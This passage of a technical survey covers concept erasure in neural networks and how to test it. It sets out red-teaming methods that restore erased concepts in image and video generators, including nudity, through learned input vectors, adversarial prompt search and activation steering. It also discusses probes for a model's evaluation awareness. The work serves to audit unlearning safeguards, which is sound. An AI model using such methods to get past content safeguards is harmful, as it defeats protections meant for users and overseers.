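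INLP then projects out the direction (1, 1). The common inputs all move to (0, 0), which destroys the task information in 90 per cent of cases. The rare ones move to (2, −2) and (−2, 2), where the concept is still readable. Consider a fixed task classifier that uses only the second entry. Before erasure, its input did not depend on the concept. Now, when the second entry was originally 1, the classifier receives 0 if the concept is present and 2 if it is absent. A second round of INLP would remove the direction (1, −1) and leave every input at (0, 0).

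Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in trained language models. They trained task classifiers on data in which the concept had only one value, so the classifiers did not use the concept and successful erasure should have left them unchanged. In one experiment, the task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Whenever the task and concept labels were associated, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. Stopping early was not safe either. On synthetic text where the labels agreed 80 per cent of the time, the task classifier's accuracy began to fall only after it had become more dependent on the concept than it was before erasure.

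Adversarial training had similar problems. In the contradiction task, the concept probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level that depended on how often the concept and task labels agreed. Task features alone would predict the concept about that well, so Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell from the probe's accuracy whether the concept's own features were gone. They instead measured the task classifier's accuracy on inputs where the usual association is reversed, relative to a classifier that never used the concept. By this measure, adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words without eliminating it, and did not significantly reduce reliance on the concept in their other three datasets.

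The proofs assume fixed representations with neatly separated features, and the experiments cover only two families of eraser. In response, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) proposed an eraser that fits probes for the concept and the task together and requires their directions to be perpendicular, in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*. It kept more task information than earlier erasers, but how well it works depends on how close to perpendicular the two sets of features are in the model.

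### Balanced and stratified probe data

A more direct remedy is to break the association in the probe's data. Kumar and colleagues suggest training the concept probe only on inputs with the same value of W. In the two-entry example, a probe trained on inputs whose second entry is 1 has to separate (1, 1) from (−3, 1), so it uses only the first entry. Alternatively, a tester can select or weight the data so that all four combinations of W and Z are equally common.

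Balancing Z alone is not enough. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object in an image model, using equal numbers of images with and without the object. They then trained a second set of probes, using as positive examples only images that the first set had wrongly classified as containing the object. The second "horse" probe, for example, was trained without any images of horses. The second set still detected the real objects with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the first set and 50 per cent for chance.

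Balancing two correlated variables in the training data can change what a probe learns. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes meant to detect whether a language model is facing a test or an ordinary request. Test questions usually have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, and ordinary requests do not. A probe trained on such data misclassified 94.5 per cent of ordinary requests as tests when another model had rewritten them in a test format. When trained on all four combinations of purpose and format, the probe made this mistake for only 7.2 per cent.

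That result may overstate the improvement. The balanced probe's test prompts all came from benchmark datasets, and its ordinary requests, including the rewritten ones, all came from one collection of chats. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise the source of the text. Balancing removes only the associations that the tester has thought of and labelled.

Balancing the combinations can also mean discarding most of the data, because the rarest combination limits the sample size. Only 170 of the X-rays show a tube without a pneumothorax, so a sample with equal numbers of all four combinations would contain 680 of the 19,237 images. Training a separate probe for each diagnosis avoids discarding the rest, but the rare combination still limits precision. With 170 positive cases, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is at least 0.022, even with unlimited negative cases. If a combination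 never occurs, we cannot tell from the data whether a probe has learned the concept or the correlated variable.

Whitening the representation before training a probe may help when labels for W are missing. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that maximum-margin probes are biased towards directions in which the representation varies a lot, and that whitening removes this bias. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points in a test where a probe identified birds against misleading backgrounds. It gave no significant gain in the contradiction task with negation words, probably because the misleading feature there did not lie along a direction of large variance.

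## Recovery in later layers and by downstream classifiers

The tests so far have mostly probed a representation at the layer where the eraser changed it. Later layers of the network, or new classifiers trained on the erased vectors, can recover a concept that such a probe missed, unless the erased values meet a strict condition.

### The data-processing argument

Draw a cut through the network so that everything after it depends on the input only through the values that cross the cut. Let C be the collection of all these values, and let g be any later computation. If C is independent of the concept Z, then for any set S of possible outputs,

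P(g(C) ∈ S | Z = z) = P(C ∈ g⁻¹(S) | Z = z) = P(C ∈ g⁻¹(S))

where g⁻¹(S) is the set of values of C that lead to an output in S. The last expression does not depend on z, so the output is independent of Z as well. Random numbers drawn independently of C and Z, such as those a language model uses to sample words, don't change this. If some information crosses the cut, the data-processing inequality, I(g(C); Z) ≤ I(C; Z), limits what any later layer can know.

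The argument requires C to include every value that crosses the cut, and these values must be jointly independent of Z, not just individually. The independence must also be complete, because V-information, unlike mutual information, can grow from one layer to the next.

In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, the cut after a layer consists of the vectors at all positions. When the model generates text, the early layers process each new word and can copy the concept into its vector from unedited values computed for the prompt. The eraser therefore has to run at the new positions too.

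### A nonlinear layer can make the concept linear

In the earlier one-dimensional example, which LEACE leaves unchanged, h is +1 or −1 when Z = 0 and always 0 when Z = 1. Many networks apply the function ReLU(x), which returns x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A layer with two such units can compute

ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h) = |h|

This equals 1 when Z = 0 and 0 when Z = 1. A linear probe at the next layer therefore predicts Z perfectly, even though no linear probe at the layer before it could do better than a constant under any convex loss.

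In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found a possible case of this in a small Mamba network trained to report whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits was odd or even. The eraser, INLP, targeted that answer. Removing 23 directions from the last layer's output lowered a new linear probe's accuracy to 51.4 per cent (chance is 50), but the network still solved the task as well as before. Only a normalisation step and the output layer came after the edit. Normalisation is nonlinear, so it might have made the answer readable again, or there may have been a linear rule that logistic regression failed to find. This was the only run in the study where a completed erasure had no effect on the task.

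### Separate positions can hold the concept together

Suppose a transformer's vector at one position holds a fair coin flip A, and its vector at another holds B = A XOR Z, where Z is also a fair coin flip, independent of A. Neither value alone carries any information about Z, but together they determine it. Even a perfect nonlinear probe of a single position will therefore predict Z no better than chance.

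An attention layer can combine the two, because it takes a weighted average of values computed from several positions and usually adds the result to the old vector at each position. With equal weights it can compute (A + B)/2, and doubling this and subtracting 1 gives A + B − 1. This is +1 or −1 when Z = 0 and 0 when Z = 1, as in the one-dimensional example. Two ReLU units in the next step can turn it into a number that separates the classes perfectly. So one ordinary transformer block can recover Z even after an eraser has made each position's vector independent of Z on its own.

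### Paths around the edit

Each transformer block adds its output to its input, and the running sum is called the residual stream. If an eraser edits only what one block adds, the stream may still carry the concept to later blocks.

Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, studied this kind of redundancy in AION-1, a transformer trained on astronomical observations. They used it to predict a galaxy's redshift, a measure of its distance, from an image and a few brightness measurements. One of the twelve attention heads in the first block seemed to encode the galaxy's spatial extent. A linear probe on that head's output explained 76.7 per cent of the variance in spatial extent among held-out galaxies (R² = 0.767). Setting the head's output to zero hardly changed the redshift predictions. A probe on the other eleven heads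 explained 77.1 per cent of the variance, so the rest of the block could supply nearly the same information.

A single vector can also contain more than one copy of a concept. Jiang gives the example h = (y, y), with a probe that reads only the first entry. Removing that entry leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new probe or a later layer can still recover y from the second entry. In 58 of 60 runs on small networks, a refitted probe stayed within 0.02 of its original accuracy after one direction was removed.

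An edit may also come too late to remove a concept's effects on later computation, as *Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes for visual cues in image classifiers. For example, if a classifier had already used a snowy background to raise its score for "wolf", removing the background from a later representation would leave the raised score in place.

### Measurements after the edited layer

Zhang and colleagues also measured recovery at every stage of AION-1. They fitted LEACE to erase spatial extent from the average of the first block's 585 output vectors, and applied it to each vector. They then trained new linear probes on the average vector at each later stage. The table gives the probes' R² for spatial extent and redshift.

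| Stage | Extent, original | Extent, after LEACE | Redshift, original | Redshift, after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 output (edited) | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.715 |
| Block 2, after attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 |
| Block 2 output | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.836 | 0.817 |
| Block 4 output | 0.928 | 0.916 | 0.866 | 0.837 |
| Block 8 output | 0.936 | 0.916 | 0.901 | 0.857 |
| Block 12 output | 0.936 | 0.914 | 0.918 | 0.865 |

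The zero in the edited row is weak evidence of erasure because the eraser and the probe were trained on the same galaxies. The next row shows that a single attention step made spatial extent almost as readable as it was before the edit.

One reason this can happen is that LEACE's guarantee covers only the average vector. Suppose two positions hold z and −z. Their average is always zero, so a probe of the average finds nothing and LEACE has nothing to remove. But a head that attends only to the first position outputs z. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know whether AION-1 recomputed the erased signal or formed a different one.

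The edit had a lasting effect. At the end of the network, the R² for redshift was 0.054 lower than without erasure, whereas a control eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered it by only 0.011. The recovered signal therefore did not fully replace the original, even though a probe could read spatial extent from it nearly as well.

Rupa and Andy found a weaker recovery in Pythia-70M, which has six layers. They measured a probe's accuracy at telling held-out memorised texts from altered versions, minus its accuracy at telling two altered versions apart. Removing the probe's direction after the fourth layer reduced this difference from 0.643 to 0.161 at that layer. Part of the reduction persisted at the fifth layer, and the signal had partly returned by the sixth. Averaged over all six layers, the difference fell from 0.323 to 0.193.

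They also showed that the choice of position matters. Their training method aligned memorised and altered texts only at the last position, and linear probes on the average over all positions were still 91 to 96 per cent accurate in layers 3 to 5, counting a reversed probe as successful. Training on the average vectors instead lowered this to between 55 and 57 per cent, but the best nonlinear probes still reached 70 to 79 per cent there, and a linear probe reached 93 per cent in layer 6. These figures come from only seven texts. With shuffled labels, the best layer's score exceeds 93 per cent about one time in twenty, so the layer 6 result is suggestive at most.

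### Concept scrubbing

If later layers can rebuild a concept, one response is to erase it again at each of them. Belrose and colleagues call this concept scrubbing. The procedure works through the network in order:

1. Run the labelled data up to the first layer's input and fit LEACE there.
2. Apply the eraser and pass the edited vectors through that layer.
3. Fit a new LEACE eraser on the vectors that come out, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

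The order matters because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive. If erasers were fitted to the unedited network and then switched on together, they would use the wrong means and covariances and could leave part of the concept behind. INLP is unsuitable for repeated use because it removes so many dimensions at each layer that a transformer's output becomes gibberish, according to Belrose and colleagues.

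They scrubbed part of speech from two families of language models, using about four million tokens to fit the erasers and about the same number to measure the effect. The table gives the models' loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The random control removes the same number of dimensions, chosen at random, and SAL is an earlier linear eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between entries. The last column gives the loss from predicting each token from its frequency alone.

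| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. SAL raised the loss much more than LEACE did, although both target the same linear information, so much of SAL's effect must come from changes beyond removing that information. LEACE also made both Pythia models in the table worse than a predictor that ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information alone should not do that, so the frozen layers were probably also performing poorly on inputs unlike those they were trained on.

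The increase in loss shows that scrubbing changed the models, but does not verify that the concept was gone. LEACE guarantees only that a linear probe can't recover a word's part of speech from that word's own vector. A nonlinear probe might still recover it, as might a linear probe on the next word's vector. The researchers also edited the normalised input of each block, not the residual stream, which could still carry the concept past the edits. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) similarly used scrubbing to remove syntactic features from translation and semantic-parsing models and see how their predictions changed.

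### Classifiers trained on erased vectors

People who receive erased representations often train a linear classifier on them for another task, such as predicting a person's profession. Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether this classifier's predictions can reveal the erased concept, Z. They call a representation log-linearly guarded if no log-linear model (logistic regression, or its version for several classes) can use it to reduce the cross-entropy for Z by a small margin ε or more.

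They proved that a two-class downstream classifier's answers leak less than ε, provided that every model involved outputs only two probabilities, one on each side of its decision boundary. The reason is easiest to see when leakage is measured by accuracy. Anyone guessing Z from a yes-or-no answer can only use the answer directly, reverse it or ignore it. Each strategy is itself a linear classifier of the erased representation, so none can predict Z more accurately than the best linear classifier.

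If both values of Z are equally common and no linear classifier predicts Z with accuracy ε or more above chance, then any linear classifier's rate of "yes" answers can differ between the two groups by at most 2ε. For example, if ε is one percentage point and a linear rule selects job applicants, the selection rates for men and women could differ by at most two percentage points. This bound holds even if gender is unbalanced within each profession.

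LEACE does not guarantee this condition, because equal class means can coexist with high linear accuracy, as they do in the one-dimensional example.

The protection can fail completely when the downstream classifier has more than two labels. Suppose the concept is present at the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), all equally common. Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so logistic regression cannot beat a constant prediction. But a linear classifier with four labels, one for each point, can label every point correctly if it uses the points themselves as its weight vectors. For the input (1, 1), for example, the correct label scores 2 and the others score −2, 0 and 0. A second linear classifier can then use the chosen label to predict without error whether the concept is present.

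The scores are linear functions of the representation, so a linear probe still cannot recover Z from them. Choosing the highest score is the nonlinear step that reveals Z. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the same construction works whenever flat boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of Z. A linear output layer can therefore use a concept that linear probes cannot find, contrary to the earlier view. A language model's output layer has many more than two possible answers, since it chooses among thousands of tokens.

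They tested the theory on BERT representations of biographies, after linear erasure of gender had reduced the accuracy of linear probes to within two points of the majority baseline. For 15 pairs of professions, ordinary two-way profession classifiers leaked very little about gender. Two-way classifiers trained to reveal gender leaked somewhat more, and four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the gender information. These labels were trained to reveal gender and did not correspond to professions, so the experiment shows that such a leak is possible, but not how often ordinary classifiers cause one.

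A nonlinear probe can detect this leak, because a classifier with eight labels followed by a second classifier amounts to a small neural network. Erasers that resist nonlinear probes should therefore also limit the leak. After Simai and colleagues erased gender from the same kind of biographies, a neural network, a Gaussian-kernel SVM and a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted gender with accuracies of 54.3 to 56.8 per cent, compared with a baseline of 53.7 per cent.

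Refitting the downstream classifier can also reverse part of the erasure's effect in ordinary use. Belrose and colleagues compared how often a classifier correctly predicted the profession of women and of men in the same profession. The typical difference was 0.198 before erasure and 0.084 after LEACE. When they refitted the classifier on the erased vectors, its accuracy rose from 77.3 to 78.1 per cent, but the difference rose to 0.158. Since this measure compares people within a profession, some of the remaining difference may come from conditional leakage, which LEACE does not target.

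A language model's existing output layer can also be used to test for recovery. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured whether the model's next-word probabilities still depended on a concept such as singular or plural. They split each vector into the part that an eraser removes and the part that remains, then paired the remaining parts with removed parts from other contexts to break the association between the two. Without this step, if a text used "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, the choice of verb would reveal the number even after a perfect edit. By this measure, a single LEACE direction held a large share of the information about verb number. The result applies to the fixed output layer, and a newly trained classifier might still find more of that information in the remaining part.

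### What to probe

With the eraser switched on, the tester should train new linear and nonlinear probes at every later layer and compare them with probes of the unedited network at the same layers. New probes are needed because a probe trained at one layer may not work at another. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) found that concept directions rotated while the network was assembling a concept, with an average cosine of 0.285 between the first and last directions, an angle of about 73 degrees.

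*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) summarises such a sweep by probing the input vectors and every layer and reporting the highest accuracy. The tester should pick the layer on validation data. The study trained its probes on examples of rules the model had kept and tested them on examples of deleted rules. A high score can show that the old encoding is intact, but a low score could mean either that the information is gone or that its encoding has changed, so a test of erasure needs probes trained on the erased cases.

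Probes also need access to several positions at once. Concatenating all the vectors in AION-1 would give 449,280 numbers per galaxy, too many for most training sets. A small probe with its own attention layer is more practical. To check that it can combine positions, the tester can plant a random bit at one position and the XOR of that bit with a random label at another, then train the probe to predict the label. A probe that reads one position at a time, or a linear probe of the average, will miss this signal.

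Finally, the tester should train classifiers on the erased vectors and try to predict Z from their outputs, using both the chosen labels and the full scores. These should be the kinds of classifier that recipients are likely to use, including those with many classes. If the concept is related to the task, the tester should repeat the test among inputs with the same correct answer.

If any of these later probes succeeds, the values that crossed the cut were not independent of Z, even if every probe at the edited layer failed. A probe at layer 12 is in effect a probe of layer 1 that uses the layers in between for most of its computation. But those layers were not trained to expose the concept, so if the later probes fail, a different computation might still recover it.

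## Behavioural tests of an erased concept

A network's outputs can show whether it still uses an erased concept and whether it can still produce it, but these need different tests. A model that ranks job applicants could rely on gender without ever writing about it, so a tester would look for gender's influence on the rankings. If someone has erased cats from an image generator, it should be unable to draw one, however a user asks.

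### Testing whether a model uses a concept

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by erasing a concept and measuring how the model's predictions changed. They applied the method to BERT, which predicts words from their context:

1. Collect BERT's final vectors for 100,000 words labelled with a grammatical property, and run INLP until a linear classifier scores within one point of the majority baseline.
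2. Pass the projected vectors to BERT's output layer, which stays as it was.
3. Compare the predicted words with those of the unedited model.

Two controls help to interpret the difference. The first removes the same number of randomly chosen directions to show how much damage any removal of that size does. The second gives the property's correct label back to the model as an extra input and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

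The table gives the results for the last layer. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its original accuracy was 94 per cent.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
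| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

The clearest evidence that the network uses a concept is for the 12 parts of speech. Erasing them lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for random removal, and restoring the label raised accuracy above its original level. But a concept can be easy to read from a layer without being used there. A linear probe could find the start of a phrase with 85.1 per cent accuracy, against a baseline of 59.3 per cent, yet erasing phrase boundaries did not hurt word prediction at all.

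Elazar and colleagues also report almost no rank correlation (0.085) between a property's probe accuracy and the effect of erasing it. With only six properties, however, a rank correlation would have to be almost perfect to be significant, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence.

The researchers also conclude that BERT's word predictions depend on grammatical roles, but the evidence for this is weak. INLP removed 738 directions from vectors with 768 entries, and removing 738 random directions harmed the predictions nearly as much. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, so that it had to guess from context, accuracy was 4.7 per cent after either kind of removal. The method counts a concept as used only if erasing it does more harm than random removal, so the hidden-word test gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles.

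Averages can also hide where a concept matters. With the word hidden, erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy from 42.9 to 34.3 per cent on nouns, but from 82.3 to 16.6 per cent on determiners such as "the". BERT often replaced small grammatical words with nouns and verbs, for example "and" with "rotate".

### Why outputs can change, or stay the same, for the wrong reason

Erasing a concept may change the outputs by damaging other information that the network uses. Kumar and colleagues found that INLP could reduce a task classifier to random guessing even though the classifier had never used the erased concept. Removing an equal number of random directions only partly controls for this, because the directions that INLP chooses may carry far more of the vectors' variation than random ones. A stricter control would move the vectors as far as INLP does, or erase an unrelated concept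 that is about as prominent.

The label control also has a weakness, because the label helps even when nothing has been erased. Giving it to the unedited BERT and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so full recovery in the table would be 97 or 98 per cent rather than 94. Accuracy for the 45 parts of speech recovered only to 92.7 per cent, which suggests that INLP removed something else as well.

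Guerner and colleagues propose measuring the damage separately from the erasure. Among words with the same value of the concept, such as plural verbs, they ask how much the edited vector still reveals about which word comes next. A good eraser leaves this quantity nearly unchanged while the vector's information about the concept falls to zero. (The validation-probe scores for completeness and selectivity make a similar distinction inside the network.)

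If the outputs do not change, the eraser may have left a usable copy of the concept, or later layers may have rebuilt it. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech at one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes at later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than probes on the unedited model. The model may also have used the concept in layers before the edited one. Erasing phrase boundaries hurt the prediction of hidden words most in layers 5 to 7, so their irrelevance at the last layer does not show that BERT ignores them.

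Amnesic probing assumes that the eraser works and uses it to test whether a model depends on a concept. To check an eraser, a tester can instead start with a model known to depend on the concept. The tester can prepare pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, such as biographies with the names and pronouns swapped, and count how often the model's answer after erasure differs within a pair. If erasure is complete, the swap should change the answer no more often than an irrelevant edit of the same size. Such pairs are hard to write for many concepts, which is one reason to edit representations instead. For example, changing a word's part of speech usually requires changing other parts of the sentence.

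### Asking for the concept

The simplest test of whether a model can still produce a concept is to ask it for that concept. For a language model that has unlearned hazardous biology, the tester might pose multiple-choice questions and check that accuracy has fallen to chance, which is 25 per cent with four options. The tester should also ask open questions, because a model that fails to pick the right letter may still be able to explain the answer.

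Rephrasing and translating the test questions shows whether the edit depends on wording. If the unlearning data were all in English, training may have changed the response to English phrases and left the same knowledge available in French. Descriptions that never name the concept serve the same purpose, and some image benchmarks already include them, as Shi, Wei and colleagues note in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026). Every version of the test also has to be run on the original model as a positive control.

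A set of prompts supports a statistical claim only about prompts like those in the set. Suppose the tester draws n prompts at random from some population and the model never produces the concept. The 95 per cent upper limit on its rate of producing it is then

1 − 0.05^{1/n} ≈ 3/n

For 300 prompts, the limit is 1 per cent. If the true rate were that high, another 300 prompts from the same population would have a 95 per cent chance of producing the concept at least once. If the prompts are made from a few templates, they count as fewer than 300 independent prompts, which raises the limit.

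Even this limit does not apply to people who search for a prompt that works, because their prompts do not come from the population the tester sampled. Lu and colleagues tested an image generator edited with an eraser called UCE, and it produced the erased concept for 4.4 per cent of ordinary prompts. An automated search for adversarial prompts raised this to 26.8 per cent, and learning a new input vector for the concept raised it to 71.2 per cent.

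### Avoiding a concept and losing it

Lu and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a concept and losing it by how the prompt guides an image generator. Diffusion generators start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer guides the model toward the concept, but the model could still generate it if something else guided it there. In destruction-based removal, the prompt guides the model as before, but the model has become unlikely to generate the concept under any guidance and produces something similar instead.

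Researchers tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three artists' styles, and generated more than 100,000 images. UCE rewrites the cross-attention weights with a formula, and RECE repeats this kind of edit to catch inputs that still produce the concept. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes other parts of the image network. Gradient ascent directly lowers the concept's likelihood. The task-vector method trains the model to draw the concept more often, then applies the opposite change to the weights. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and trains the model against them.

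Each test gives the concept a different route back:

- Learning an input vector that makes the erased model draw the concept.
- Letting the original model do the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model the rest.
- Adding extra random noise at every step, at several strengths, and keeping the image that best matches the concept's name.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept and, in the last column, unrelated concepts the model should still be able to draw.

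| Eraser | Ordinary prompt | Learned input | Started by original model | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
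| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

These methods give similar results on an ordinary prompt but different results on the other tests. Lu and colleagues classify UCE and both versions of ESD as avoidance, and gradient ascent as closest to destruction. No single test would have been enough. STEREO withstood the learned inputs and the noise, but produced the concept in a fifth of cases when the original model had begun the image. The task-vector method also resisted learned inputs, but could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night* when part of van Gogh's painting was missing.

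The methods that scored best on the erasure tests also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. After gradient ascent, the classifier recognised unrelated concepts only 52.2 per cent of the time, compared with 75.0 per cent after UCE. A low score in the middle columns is therefore evidence of targeted removal only if the score in the last column stays high.

Some of the tests are also less sensitive than they seem. In the filling-in test, the classifier judged the whole picture, including the part that the researchers had supplied. Its accuracy was between 61.7 and 69.1 per cent for all seven erasers and 77.7 per cent for the unedited model, so it is a poor measure of what each model added. Measuring the similarity between the filled-in area and the concept's name distinguishes the methods better, and this similarity was lowest for STEREO.

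The later version of the study adds a test with a guiding classifier. The researchers trained a small network to estimate how likely a half-finished image is to contain the concept, and used the network's gradient to push each generation step toward a higher estimate. This brought back traces of concepts in some models where the other tests had not.

### Restoring a concept with a fixed direction

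Shi and colleagues tried to restore erased concepts by changing the generator's activations, but not its weights or the prompt. They tested their method, SAE-Audit, on 13 concepts and six erasers applied to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. The concepts are four objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity.

For each concept they wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same street. They kept cases in which the original model drew the concept and the erased model did not. In about a fifth of all cases, the erased model's image still scored above the threshold for suppression. The threshold for cats was very low, about 0.003, so some of these images may not contain a visible cat. Of the 78 combinations of concept and eraser, 67 had enough cases left to continue.

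The next step uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Shi and colleagues trained one at each of three layers, on activations from the original model alone. They then looked for features that responded reliably to the concept in the original model and much less in the erased one, and took the ten best at each layer. The average responses of these features in the original model define a direction v. While the erased model generates an image, the audit changes each activation vector h at those layers to

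h′ = h + αv

The direction is the same for every prompt, step and position in the image. The researchers chose the strength α on one set of scenes and measured the results on another. As a control, they added random features with the same set of values. They counted a concept as restored if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with the control and the difference was significant.

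The table gives the results for the better of two rules for choosing the layers. The last column uses a simpler direction, which is calculated without selecting features and is the difference between the original model's average activations with and without the concept.

| Type of concept | Combinations restored | Detection rate, selected features | Detection rate, random features | Detection rate, average difference |
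|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 of 23 | 68% | 4% | 20% |
| Styles | 5 of 19 | 24% | 1% | 37% |
| Characters and logos | 7 of 20 | 17% | 1% | 4% |
| Nudity | 5 of 5 | 66% | 5% | 18% |

The audit restored the concept in 32 of 54 combinations where the eraser had edited only cross-attention, compared with 5 of 13 for ESD-u, which edits other weights. This fits with avoidance, because editing the connection between prompt and image leaves the layers that generate the object largely unchanged.

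All five restored styles were Seurat's. But the average-difference direction met the 20-point margin in 9 of the 14 combinations for Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, so the erasers had not removed those painters' styles in every case. For Monet under ESD-u, that direction produced the style in 88 per cent of images, while the selected features never did. Shi and colleagues therefore treat a failed audit as a fact about the direction and layers tried, "never a certificate that the concept is gone".

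Detections can also overstate what came back. Some images had cat fur but no cat, and in others repeated bicycle frames filled the picture and displaced the rider described in the prompt. The researchers consulted test results while making some design choices, so they call the main results exploratory and ran a smaller experiment with everything fixed beforehand. For cats erased with UCE, the detector then found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for the random control. The rate for this combination in the main experiment was 68 per cent. Part of the difference arises because the smaller experiment kept all its scenes, including those in which the detector missed the original model's cats. The detector found a cat in only 21 of the original model's 48 images. In a separate sample of 20 images per condition, human raters recognised a cat in 12 with the audit's direction and in 2 with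 the random direction.

### Could the audit be supplying the concept?

The direction v comes from the original model, which can draw cats, so the audit may be adding the concept to the erased model rather than revealing that it was still there. The random control doesn't rule this out. It shows that an arbitrary push of similar make-up won't produce a cat, but that would be true whether the cat in the audit came from v or from the erased model.

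One of the audit's own experiments strengthens the objection. Shi and colleagues added the cat direction while the erased model was drawing dogs. The detector found cats in 29 of 40 images, compared with 3 of 40 with random features and 2 of 40 with nothing added. With 40 prompts for trucks, it found 5 cats with the cat direction and none with random features. So the direction can make the model draw a cat when the prompt doesn't ask for one, as well as help it respond to the word "cat".

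But the direction is one fixed vector per layer, added equally everywhere, so it cannot specify where the ears go or how the cat is sitting. The erased model has to turn it into an image that suits the scene, so at least some of the ability to draw cats must lie in the model's weights. It is unclear how specific that ability is. The model may have kept its knowledge of cats and lost only the link from the word "cat" to that knowledge. Or the direction may specify something like "small, furry, pointed ears", which a model with no knowledge of cats could draw using what it knows about other animals.

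Shi and colleagues say that the audit measures how the model responds to the direction supplied. They leave open whether the edit only weakened the concept, the direction bypassed the edit, or the model built the concept from the supplied information, and they do not claim to know how much of the concept the erased model retained.

A model trained from scratch on data without any cats would help to decide between these explanations. If the same procedure produced cats there too, its success on an erased model would be weak evidence of retained knowledge. Training such a model is expensive for a large generator but feasible for a small one. The practical threat is limited, because anyone who has the original model can use it to draw cats. The audit is useful mainly as evidence about what an attacker might obtain by other means.

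### Learning only an input

In *PROBE*, Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026) try to avoid the objection by changing even less. They test text-to-video generators, freeze every weight, and train only the vectors that represent a few made-up words, usually five, which they then insert into prompts. To train the vectors, they add noise to short videos of the concept and adjust the vectors until the erased model can remove the noise well. A second term in the loss compares the model's estimate of the clean video with the real one, to keep the vectors from merely capturing things that often accompany the concept, such as the leash and grass around a dog.

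The table shows how often detectors found the concept in videos from CogVideoX-2B, a model with two billion parameters. Before erasure, the rates were 56.1 per cent for nudity and 56.2 per cent for ten kinds of object.

| Eraser | Nudity, erased | Nudity, after PROBE | Objects, erased | Objects, after PROBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegPrompt | 42.8% | 56.2% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| SAFREE | 35.2% | 56.2% | 14.5% | 19.5% |
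| T2VUnlearning | 19.6% | 28.9% | 7.4% | 10.3% |

NegPrompt adds words to the prompt that the model should avoid, and SAFREE adjusts activations during generation. Neither changes the weights, so the concept is certainly still in them, and these two rows serve as positive controls for PROBE. PROBE passes for nudity, where it fully restores the rate, but for objects it recovers only about a third of the loss under NegPrompt and an eighth under SAFREE. A low score after PROBE is therefore weak evidence that T2VUnlearning, which does change the weights, has removed an object.

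PROBE still found more than a search over ordinary words. For nudity under T2VUnlearning, an established prompt-search method raised the figure only from 19.6 to 20.5 per cent. A tester who relied on that search might have concluded that the remaining 19.6 per cent was the worst case.

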